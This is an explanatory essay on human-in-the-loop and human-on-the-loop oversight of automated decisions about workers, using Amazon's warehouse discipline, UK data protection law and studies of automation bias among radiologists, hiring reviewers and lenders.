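# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of automated decisions, and whether workers' consent to them is meaningful

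## How automated decisions about workers are made, and where a human and consent come in

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. In OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), the union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam describes its spread from platform work, such as app-based delivery, to warehouses, factories, call centres and law firms. Algorithmic management usually comes with two safeguards. One is a person who either approves each decision before it takes effect (a human in the loop) or monitors a system that decides by default and steps in when needed (a human on the loop). The other is the worker's consent, often given by signing a form at the start of the job.

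On 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon described one such system in a letter answering a charge before the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that polices how employers treat workers who organise. The charge was brought on behalf of a worker whom Amazon had dismissed from its Baltimore warehouse for missing productivity rates. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracks each worker's rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) made the letter public on 25 April 2019 in The Verge, a technology news site, and included Amazon's response that supervisors can override the process. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time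 workers at the site for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly a tenth of the workforce.

Amazon then went further and disowned the letter. The company told the radio station KUOW that its outside lawyer had made a mistake and that it was trying to correct the record with the board. But the two accounts are closer than they look, judging by the summary of the letter in KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Managers asked workers each day about absences such as bathroom breaks, and could stop a warning if they accepted the explanation. On the lawyer's account, the dismissal that followed several warnings was still automatic.

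Both accounts come from interested parties. The NLRB docket page *Amazon, Inc* (2018) lists a Baltimore charge of retaliation for collective activity, dated 1 August 2018. The board approved its withdrawal on 13 September, nine days after the letter. The place and dates fit, but the docket does not confirm that it is the same case. If it is, the lawyer had good reason to stress the automation, because a dismissal is hard to call retaliation if no supervisor was involved. Amazon's press office had reason to play the automation down, because it faced headlines about robots firing people. The withdrawal would also mean that the board never ruled on which account was right.

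### From a scanner to a warning

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) for another warehouse, JFK8 on Staten Island in New York, show more closely where people enter such a process. The guidelines cover "time off task" (TOT), meaning gaps in a worker's assigned activity. The process starts with data on when each worker is and is not on the job. Software adds up every gap of five minutes or more to produce a score, and a fixed scale turns the score into a recommended penalty. A total of 30 to 59 minutes leads to a first written warning, 60 to 119 minutes in one day to a final warning, and two hours in one day to dismissal. Penalties rise faster for repeat cases within twelve months, so a worker already on a final warning loses the job at 30 minutes. The last step is the action, when a manager delivers the warning.

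After the recommendation, the manager holds a "seek to understand" conversation with the worker and deducts time for what Amazon calls "true barriers", such as faults in the tracking. Someone in human resources then approves the warning before the manager delivers it.

The manager's judgement can decide whether a worker gets a warning. Suppose the software shows 95 minutes. The standard deductions are 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 for each of two paid breaks, which leaves 49 minutes and a first written warning. If the manager also accepts that the tracking failed for 20 minutes, 29 remain and the worker gets no warning.

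It operates within narrow limits, however. The software determines whom managers question, since they use it to find the "top offender" and may move to the next name if the first has a good explanation. The warning is also mostly written in advance, with a blank for the worker's explanation directly before a standard sentence declaring the behaviour a violation of company policy. The exact thresholds may be out of date, because Amazon said in June 2021 that it would average time off task over a longer period, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

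JFK8's written guidelines seem closer to the process in Amazon's public reply than to the one in its lawyer's letter. But JFK8 is a different site, the guidelines cover idle time rather than productivity rates, and written instructions are weak evidence of what busy managers do.

The number of cases gives some reason for doubt. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) drew on internal records from the same warehouse, which had about 5,300 employees. Amazon issued over 13,000 notices there in a year, or more than 1,000 a month. Gerald Bryson received an earlier notice, in 2018, after he counted thousands of items by hand over three days and made 22 errors, such as counting 19 products in a bin that held 20. According to the notice, he would be fired for six such lapses within a year.

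In a hypothetical example on the same scale, a parcel depot has a system that flags 1,000 cases of slow work a month for a formal warning. All the depot's workers have signed a form agreeing to be monitored. The flag is wrong in 100 of the cases, perhaps because a scanner lost its connection or the worker had stopped to help a colleague with a heavy load. Nobody knows in advance which 100 these are. If every flag becomes a warning, the depot issues 100 undeserved warnings a month, or 1,200 a year.

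### The law and its terms

No general data protection law like Europe's covered the Baltimore warehouse. The main law in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. It covers algorithmic management because, as OnLabor points out, all algorithmic management uses employee data. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Parliament has since amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and most of the remaining data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

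The ICO is the UK's data protection regulator, formerly the Information Commissioner's Office. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions with the same role and powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The initials still fit the name "Information Commission's Office", which the regulator used on the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising. That report lists the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so the versions updated in March 2026 are drafts and could change. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection regulators of the EU countries, and no longer includes the UK regulator. It publishes guidance on how to interpret the GDPR.

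Both laws place most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. At the depot that is normally the employer, even if another company built the software. A controller needs a lawful basis for using personal data, which means one of a few legal grounds that include consent, the needs of a contract, a legal obligation and the employer's legitimate interests. The employer might therefore be able to monitor the depot's workers lawfully even without the form they signed.

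Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person. The legal definition expressly includes performance at work, so it clearly covers the depot's measure of slowness. Profiling alone is not a decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a car insurer whose software reads drivers' social media posts and gives each driver a risk score, which is profiling. Setting the premium from that score with no meaningful human involvement is an automated decision.

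It is harder than it sounds to find the moment of decision in a chain like the depot's. The ICO's draft defines a decision broadly, as Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, a law firm's briefing, explains: it is a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what happens to a person. One could argue that the flag already meets that definition, and that the manager only arrives afterwards. The ICO warns organisations about this mistake in particular, since anyone who picks the wrong moment will also look for the human in the wrong place. (The EU's highest court has dealt with the same problem over credit scores.)

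Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if it is taken without meaningful human involvement. People may still be present throughout the process. Under the ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a process can count as solely automated even when a human enters the data. The guidance gives the example of a factory that monitors a worker's productivity and automatically sets the pay for each shift from the figures. The decision would not be solely automated if someone weighed up and interpreted the result before applying it.

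A person's click does not by itself make human involvement in a decision meaningful. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contrasts two candidates for the same job. A hiring manager weighs the first candidate's score, profile and answers. The second candidate has a low automated score, and the manager rejects them with a click. Only the first decision had meaningful human involvement.

The special rules apply only if the decision is also a significant decision, meaning that it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly serious effect. Dismissal clearly qualifies because it ends a contract. A formal warning is less certain to qualify. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* tells organisations to consider the impact on a person's employment opportunities and circumstances, and its examples include recruitment and promotion but not warnings. An employer could argue that a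 warning changes neither pay nor duties. That argument is weak if warnings count towards dismissal, as they do at JFK8, where a final warning cuts the threshold for dismissal from two hours to 30 minutes. The ICO also advises employers who cannot reliably tell which people are seriously affected to give the safeguards to everyone, which favours the worker in doubtful cases.

### Before the decision and after it

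In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO tells organisations not to confuse human involvement with human intervention. Human involvement is the part people play while a decision is being made. If it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated, however serious its effects. Human intervention comes after a solely automated significant decision, when the affected person asks for a human to review it.

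A reviewer who intervenes needs training and access to the data behind the decision, along with any new evidence from the worker. Binns and Gallo, in *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, a 2019 post for the ICO, quote EDPB guidance that the reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". They also argue that a system too complex to explain may be too complex to contest, whoever reviews the decision, because the worker cannot tell which part of the calculation to object to.

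At the depot, meaningful involvement would mean that a manager actively considers all 1,000 cases before any warning goes out, whereas intervention reaches only the workers who ask for it. If 30 of the 100 wrongly warned workers object, the other 70 warnings stand, even if the reviewer decides every objection correctly. The ICO does not accept random checks by the employer as intervention, because the worker has to be able to start the review. Once a worker asks, the employer has a month to respond, and can take two more months if the request is complex or the worker has made several.

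At JFK8, the manager's conversation and the approval from human resources come before the warning, and eligible workers can appeal afterwards to a panel of colleagues or to the site leader. Amazon excludes temporary agency staff and anyone with less than 90 days' continuous employment from these appeals. The right to human intervention in Article 22C of the UK GDPR has no such waiting period.

That right, however, applies only to solely automated decisions. An employer that has a real reviewer check each warning before it is issued no longer has to offer the intervention, explanation and chance to contest the decision that come with Article 22C. This is reasonable if the reviewer does the job. But it also gives an employer a motive to claim that someone who only clicks to approve a warning has reviewed it. If nobody challenges that claim, the employer can remove the worker's rights with almost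 no effort.

### The two questions

Whether the depot's workers had meaningful human oversight depends partly on whether the manager could have changed the warning. A manager who sees only a name and a number has little information to judge it by, and one who needs a superior's permission to cancel a flag has little power to act. Whether the worker's consent was meaningful depends partly on whether she could have refused to sign the form. If she would have lost the job by refusing, her signature is poor evidence that she agreed to the monitoring, since she may have signed only because she wanted the job. The form also mentions only monitoring, so signing it did not mean agreeing that software could issue the warning.

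The GDPR's rule on solely automated significant decisions connects human oversight to consent. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from when the UK had the same rule, lists three grounds for allowing such decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A worker's consent can therefore replace a manager's review before the decision. If she was in no position to refuse, an automated warning can take effect without anyone having had a real choice about it.

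## Approving decisions and monitoring them: what the two arrangements are

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Suppose the depot's software flags a packer for slow work on Monday morning, and the manager who handles flags is off sick all week. With a human in the loop, the warning waits for her approval, so the packer still hasn't received it by Friday. With a human on the loop, the warning goes out after 24 hours unless she stops it, so he receives it on Tuesday.

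### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this difference in cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the decision process cannot effectively produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without them, but they can step in to prevent, change or override a decision, or to alter the process itself.

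"By default" means what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes. The word "effectively" is needed because software can finish its work before anything happens to the worker. For example, a completed warning waiting in a queue for a manager's signature does not yet count as a decision.

Qualifying as a switch is much easier than qualifying as a gate. A gate must be necessary for every decision the process makes, whereas a switch needs only some possible intervention that would change the result. A manager who has never stopped a warning, and perhaps never will, is still on the loop as long as she could stop one.

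When she stops a warning, she becomes a necessary cause of that result. The worker she spares cannot tell whether she vetoed his warning or refused to approve it. But if she vetoes one warning in 1,000, the other 999 go out without any contribution from her, whereas an approver would have had to approve each of them. Baum and Laux use this to explain why live monitoring can resemble approval but is still a different arrangement.

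### Where the terms come from

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "loop" to a drawing of a literal one by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues, in which information flows from a machine's sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to its motors. A person who supervises the machine from a distance joins that circuit. In 1991, Billings described an approach in aviation called "management by consent", which requires the pilot's involvement. Consent there means the operator's approval of what the machine does, whereas in data protection law it means agreement by the people whom the machine affects.

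The contrast between "in" and "on" has an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three classes. Weapons with a human in the loop select targets and fire only on a human command. Those with a human on the loop select targets and fire under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and those with a human out of the loop do so without any human input. The report quoted a US Air Force prediction that humans would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US Defense Department's directive instead used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and counted such a system as a type of autonomous weapon.

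It was not always clear which class a weapon belonged to. Human Rights Watch's report gives two incompatible descriptions of the C-RAM, a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. According to the robotic warfare expert Peter W. Singer, the operator has only a veto, and half a second to use it. The report counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the human on the loop had such limited supervision that they were effectively out of the loop.

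The vocabulary had reached civilian policy by 2019, when an expert group set up by the EU published ethics guidelines for AI. The European Commission's summary of the guidelines lists three ways to achieve oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and "human-in-command". According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), someone in command determines how the system works at a high level. At the depot, this could be the director who decides whether to measure slowness with software at all, and who might never see a warning.

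Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find three lineages behind the phrase "human in the loop". In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the weapons debate, the human authorises serious actions. In machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model. An employer who advertises a human in the loop could therefore mean somebody who labelled examples of slow work two years ago and can do nothing for a worker whom the software flags today.

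Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor. They argue that a decision about a person does not normally flow back to the sources of information behind it, the way an instruction flows back to a robot, so there is no loop. They also accuse companies of "humanwashing", which means using the phrase to make a system look good without disclosing what the human does. They are probably right that the phrase often conceals more than it explains. But they want designers to ask instead, among other questions, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction, which is the same distinction Baum and Laux draw.

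### One step on a ten-step scale

Engineers have long graded automation by how much of a job the machine does. The best-known scale, devised by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published an influential version in 2000, and Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reproduce the original in *Human control of AI systems*. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to implement. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not take. At level 5 it carries out its selected action if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if the human asks, and at level 9 it decides what to report. At level 10 it also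 decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human anything.

The scale moves from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a human acts, and from level 6 onwards the machine goes ahead unless a human stops it. Baum and Laux object that this is a change in kind, which a scale of increasing machine authority cannot show. On the scale, it is one of nine steps and looks no bigger than the step from level 3 to level 4.

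The depot's figures support them. With 1,000 flags a month, about 230 come up during the week the manager is off with flu, and about 23 of those are wrong. At level 5 she returns to 230 flags and no worker has been warned, while at level 6 nearly all 230 warnings have gone out, including the undeserved ones.

Level 6 covers a wide range. In the original scale, the human gets notice "in plenty of time", whereas in the 2000 version the human has "a restricted time to veto". A window of half a second or 24 hours would fit the later wording.

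Even the word "veto" can mislead. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on teams of people and software agents, each participant monitored four agents that detected objects and marked their target type. In the "consent" condition, the participant confirmed or changed each mark. In the "veto" condition, the participant could review a mark and change it if necessary. The agents had the same duties in both. The researchers placed "veto" at level 7, where the machine has already acted, though most people would expect a veto to come beforehand. An employer's promise that managers can veto automated warnings may therefore not mean that they can stop a warning before the worker receives it.

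Tsamados and colleagues report that the ten-level scale has lost ground, even among the people who devised it, partly because nobody gave proper guidance on how to apply it in different settings. Graded scales remain in use. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners, mostly in software. They rate an organisation's "human oversight posture" on five levels, but add that a higher level is not inherently better.

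### Live monitoring, periodic review and limits set in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop oversight by when the person acts. In live monitoring (their term is synchronous), the person watches the system as it runs and can intervene at once. In periodic review (asynchronous), the person reads daily logs or does a weekly audit, then adjusts the system. The person can also set limits in advance (anticipatory), such as what the system may do without permission.

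Baum and Laux count setting limits as human control only if the limits apply to a system in operation, fit the particular place where an organisation uses it, and can be revised in light of results. These conditions separate it from ordinary design, which also constrains what a system does later. A depot would meet them if it told its software to ignore all gaps during scanner faults and revisited the rule every quarter, but a supplier that fixed the rule permanently before selling the software would not.

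Only live monitoring can change the individual decision. By the time the weekly auditor finds an undeserved warning, the worker already has it, and the auditor can influence only next week's warnings. Whoever sets limits acts before the case exists, and so cannot consider it.

Periodic review can help the individual worker, because an auditor who finds a mistaken warning can usually have it cancelled. But the cancellation is a new decision that corrects the first one afterwards. The difference between correcting a decision and preventing it may be small for a written warning but large for a dismissal, because the worker may have gone weeks without pay, and the cancellation depends on someone being willing to admit the error.

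The other objection is that a limit can change what happens to a particular worker. If the depot's software disregards delays caused by scanner faults, that rule spares a packer whose scanner failed from a warning. Baum and Laux would reply that the rule's author controlled the process but never judged his case. The difference matters most when a worker has a reason that nobody foresaw. The rule doesn't protect a packer who stopped to help a colleague with a heavy load, unless somebody thought of that too, whereas a live monitor can hear his explanation and act on it.

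Live monitoring is not always the best choice. If scanner faults cause 40 of the depot's 100 wrong flags each month, one good rule prevents all 40 without a manager having to notice them. Periodic review also suits large systems. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of a system under periodic review, predicts that this kind of oversight will become more common because it scales better as systems act more independently.

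| Arrangement | Who acts by default | When the human can act | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop: approval | Nobody | Before each decision takes effect | No decision takes effect |
| On the loop: live monitoring | The system | Before the decision takes effect | The decision goes ahead |
| On the loop: periodic review | The system | After decisions have taken effect | Past decisions stand and the system continues unchanged |
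| On the loop: limits set in advance | The system, within the limits | Before the case arises | The existing limits stay in force |

### Hard cases

Suppose someone in the depot's human resources office must sign every warning and has signed all of them for two years. Baum and Laux would consider this person in the loop, because no warning can be issued without the signature, however routine signing has become.

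Chiodo and colleagues would classify the same signature differently. They treat the human as an "oracle", a computer science term for an outside source that a program consults while it runs, and ask whether different answers can lead to different results. Their example is a route planner in a car. If it offers the driver one route to accept or reject, the driver can only let the program proceed or stop it, and a stop that produces no route does not count as a result. They call this arrangement "trivial monitoring" and equate it with a form of human on the loop. If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, the driver shapes the result at the end. If the driver works out the journey with the planner from the start, the driver is fully involved.

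That makes sense for a journey, since a driver without a route is no closer to the destination. In discipline, however, the worker wants no warning, so someone who can refuse to issue one has power over the outcome at stake. Baum and Laux's classification therefore seems better for decisions about workers. Chiodo and colleagues do identify a real limit on the signatory, because someone who can only sign or refuse cannot replace a dismissal with a written warning. A manager at JFK8 can do so by deducting time for a tracking fault.

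If a warning goes out automatically unless a manager vetoes it within 24 hours, she is on the loop, even if she conscientiously opens every file. When she reads a case, finds nothing wrong and lets the time run out, her attention makes no difference to that warning. Baum and Laux still see some value in it, since she would have stopped a faulty warning. But the log is the same whether or not she read the file. An employer cannot put her in the loop by recording each expiry as "deemed approval", because the warning would have gone out without her.

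The length of the window also affects whether anyone can intervene. Baum and Laux say that a driver does not meaningfully monitor a car's automatic emergency braking live, because the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct. A 24-hour window that opens on a Saturday, when no manager is at work, may leave the depot's workers no better off.

Batch review is harder to classify. Suppose the depot holds all its warnings until the last Friday of the month, when a panel reviews them. Baum and Laux describe decisions that an organisation releases only after batch review as live monitoring with a delay, since the panel can still act before any warning takes effect. This rightly separates batch review from an audit of warnings that workers already have, but it does not quite settle whether the panel is on the loop or in it. If the batch cannot go out until the panel releases it, the panel looks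 like a gate under Baum and Laux's own definition, which would put it in the loop, but if the batch goes out at five o'clock whether or not the panel has met, the panel is on the loop. An organisation could say "we review all warnings before release" in either case, so the way to tell is to check whether warnings went out in a month when the panel did not meet.

With spot checks, the arrangement can differ from one worker to the next. Say a reviewer draws 50 of the 1,000 warnings at random. If workers have already received them, this is periodic review. If the software holds those 50 until the reviewer clears them, the reviewer approves warnings for 50 workers and has no role for the other 950. The sample would contain about five of the 100 undeserved warnings, so even a perfect reviewer would leave about 95 in place. The checks would still help estimate the error rate, since five errors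 in 50 would suggest that about a tenth of all warnings are wrong.

Hiring software often makes human oversight look more complete than it is. Suppose the software keeps 20 of 200 applicants, and a manager interviews those 20 and chooses one. She is in the loop for the job offer. For the 180 rejected applicants, she is on the loop only if she can review their applications and reinstate someone before the rejections take effect, and otherwise nobody is.

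The same sequence of a software filter followed by a human decision has a different effect in discipline. At JFK8, workers whom the software passes over get no warning, whereas job applicants whom a hiring filter passes over are rejected. An employer can truthfully say in both cases that a manager makes the final decision, but only in discipline does a manager decide every case that ends badly for the person.

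The label is confusing because it depends on which decision one has in mind. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses routes by itself unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Similarly, a depot manager could have to approve every dismissal, while software sets shifts that she can change before the rota starts.

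A manager can hold both roles, but they can interfere with each other. Suppose the software repeatedly gives a father the 5 a.m. shift, the manager does not notice, and he arrives late six times because no nursery is open that early. She then has to decide whether to approve his dismissal based on a record that her inaction helped to create. Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest when the same person helps to run a process and oversees it. They suggest that someone independent should look at patterns across many cases, and that the system should show the manager where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither measure removes the tension.

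### Position and quality

Knowing whether a person is in the loop or on the loop does not tell us how well that person does the job. A manager who clicks "approve" 1,000 times a month without reading anything is in the loop. A colleague who watches the same warnings during a 24-hour window, knows how scanners fail and stops the bad ones is only on the loop, yet the workers are better off with him. When AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, keep asking users for permission, the users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue". Finding out how often human reviewers catch mistakes in practice requires experiments and records.

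In 2024, Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which Chiodo and colleagues summarise. The overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. Any of these conditions can fail under either arrangement. For example, a depot manager whose bonus depends on the number of warnings issued has the wrong intentions whether she approves warnings or vetoes them.

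The reviewer's independence also varies separately from position. Baum and Laux ask whether the human could have reached the same judgement by other means. A judge who receives a risk score still weighs it alongside the law and the facts of the case, and could have reached a judgement without it. A hospital clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system may have learned to judge danger by the system's criteria, and may keep doing so even when overriding an alert. Something similar could happen at the depot. A manager who once worked the packing line can recognise a heavy load or a badly stocked aisle, but one who has only known workers through their scores has little basis for challenging a wrong score, however much authority she has.

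Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared for the task and able to reduce the system's risks substantially. In their view, someone whose approval the process needs is part of the process, and overseeing it is a separate role, even if the same person fills both. They use this distinction to argue that good monitoring under the EU's AI Act may protect people better than a merely formal human decision under the GDPR. The distinction is useful against employers who present a compulsory click as supervision, but it is less convincing as a definition. The European Commission's summary includes the human in the loop as a way to achieve oversight, and a manager who investigates each dismissal before approving it is overseeing the software in any ordinary sense.

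Even with equally careful reviewers, the two arrangements differ in who is affected when reviewers fall behind. If an overworked manager has to approve each warning, the warnings pile up and the employer waits. If she has 24 hours to veto each one, the warnings she has no time to read go out to workers. An employer that requires approval therefore has a reason to hire more reviewers or press the existing ones to approve warnings faster. With a veto window, it can leave the manager overworked and still issue warnings on time.

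## How often human reviewers catch a system's mistakes

In most experiments that yield a comparable figure, human reviewers catch fewer than half of a system's mistakes. How many they catch depends on their experience, the kind of mistake and whether anything visibly goes wrong. Approvers and monitors tend to miss mistakes for different reasons, so a remedy that helps one may do little for the other.

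### Why approvers say yes

An approver at the depot sees the software's verdict on a case before she forms her own opinion. Mitchell and colleagues explain that this order makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision, an effect called anchoring. Automation bias can then stop her from looking any further. The scanner log might show a lost connection, but she never opens it because she already has the software's answer.

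Time pressure makes this worse, according to aviation research cited in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions use personal data. The report also describes cases in which human review failed. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Poland's employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

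Fear of blame also affects individual reviewers. The depot's approver has her name on the override if she cancels a flag and the packer turns out to have been slow. If she approves a flag that turns out to be wrong, she can blame the software. Approving is therefore safer for her even when she has doubts, and it is also quicker.

Targets can have the same effect even when reviewers are not afraid. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because management set targets for the number of notices issued.

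### Why monitors look away

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called monitoring an automatic system "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. The operator cannot check each step as the computer takes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

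She also saw that operators lose the skills they need to step in. A depot manager who used to investigate slow work herself gets far less practice once software does it, and her successor may never have had any. The cases that still need a manager are likely to be unusual ones that the software handles badly, which are also the hardest.

Reviewers' attention also fades, especially when the system is usually right. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on this and on automation bias, and traced both to how people divide their attention. They found that people neglect to monitor reliable automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, that both experts and novices do this, and that simple practice does not fix the problem. A manager who watches the warning queue while running a shift has such competing tasks. More accurate software could make her a worse monitor,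 because if one flag in 100 were wrong instead of one in ten, she would have less reason to keep checking.

The best-known failures of monitoring involve a lack of time. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and did not recognise that the plane had stalled. It crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board.

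A manager with a 24-hour veto window has much longer to act than a driver or a pilot, but she has too many cases to get through. The depot's software raises about 230 flags a week, and at 20 minutes each she could investigate 120 in a 40-hour week if she did nothing else.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medicine provides some of the clearest figures, because researchers can compare a reviewer's answer with a correct one. In a 2023 experiment described in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12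 were wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports how accurately radiologists at different experience levels rated mammograms with an AI's suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

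But the drop probably overstates the harm. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI. Correct suggestions may have helped raise the score to 80%, in which case unaided radiologists would have scored lower on the same images. A system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is also probably worse than one a hospital would buy.

In an eye-tracking experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. If this is typical, telling reviewers to use their own judgement may not reduce the bias much, since the all-clear influences which evidence they look at.

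Some reviewers keep to their own judgment when the system is wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* covers nine readers who each assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 both times for very experienced readers.

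Thirty readings per group is a small sample, but experts could plausibly resist false alarms better than false all-clears, because an alarm points to a particular spot they can inspect and dismiss, while an all-clear gives them no such spot to check. The depot's mistakes are false alarms, and each wrong flag identifies a worker and a period of time, so a manager knows what to investigate. But she has less to go on than the radiologist, who has the whole scan on the screen. The reason for a packer's delay may not be in the data, in which case she can learn it only by asking him.

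### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring software. They used data from 528 people recruited online. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally well qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which either favoured one group, to varying degrees, or favoured neither.

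Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. With moderately biased recommendations, they followed the software almost exactly. For high-status jobs, where it favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. When it recommended both White candidates and neither non-White candidate, they chose a White majority in about 90% of cases. They followed it just as closely when it favoured non-White candidates. In some conditions, even participants who called the advice poor followed it.

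The 90% result is strong evidence that bias passes through a human reviewer, but weaker evidence that people ignore a clear error in front of them. Participants had to fill three places from four equally good candidates, so they had no good reason to reject any particular one, and the software offered a way to decide. A participant who accepted both of its recommendations and added one other person chose a majority from the favoured group. No single choice was a mistake, and the bias showed only in the pattern across choices, which a reviewer with a handful of cases could hardly see.

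The data that the researchers discarded contain some evidence of the second kind. They removed all 345 trials (15% of 2,300) in which a participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whose résumé was for a different occupation and whom the software never recommended. Online participants paid a flat $8.65 may be less careful than hiring managers, or they may be about as careful as managers who have four minutes to go through a stack of résumés.

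Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a European Commission Joint Research Centre study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

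The warning made no visible difference to how much participants relied on the generic AI, which they followed as much as the fair one. But they did not follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

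Such independence did not amount to catching errors. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always accepting the advice. The generic AI still influenced who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias over nationality.

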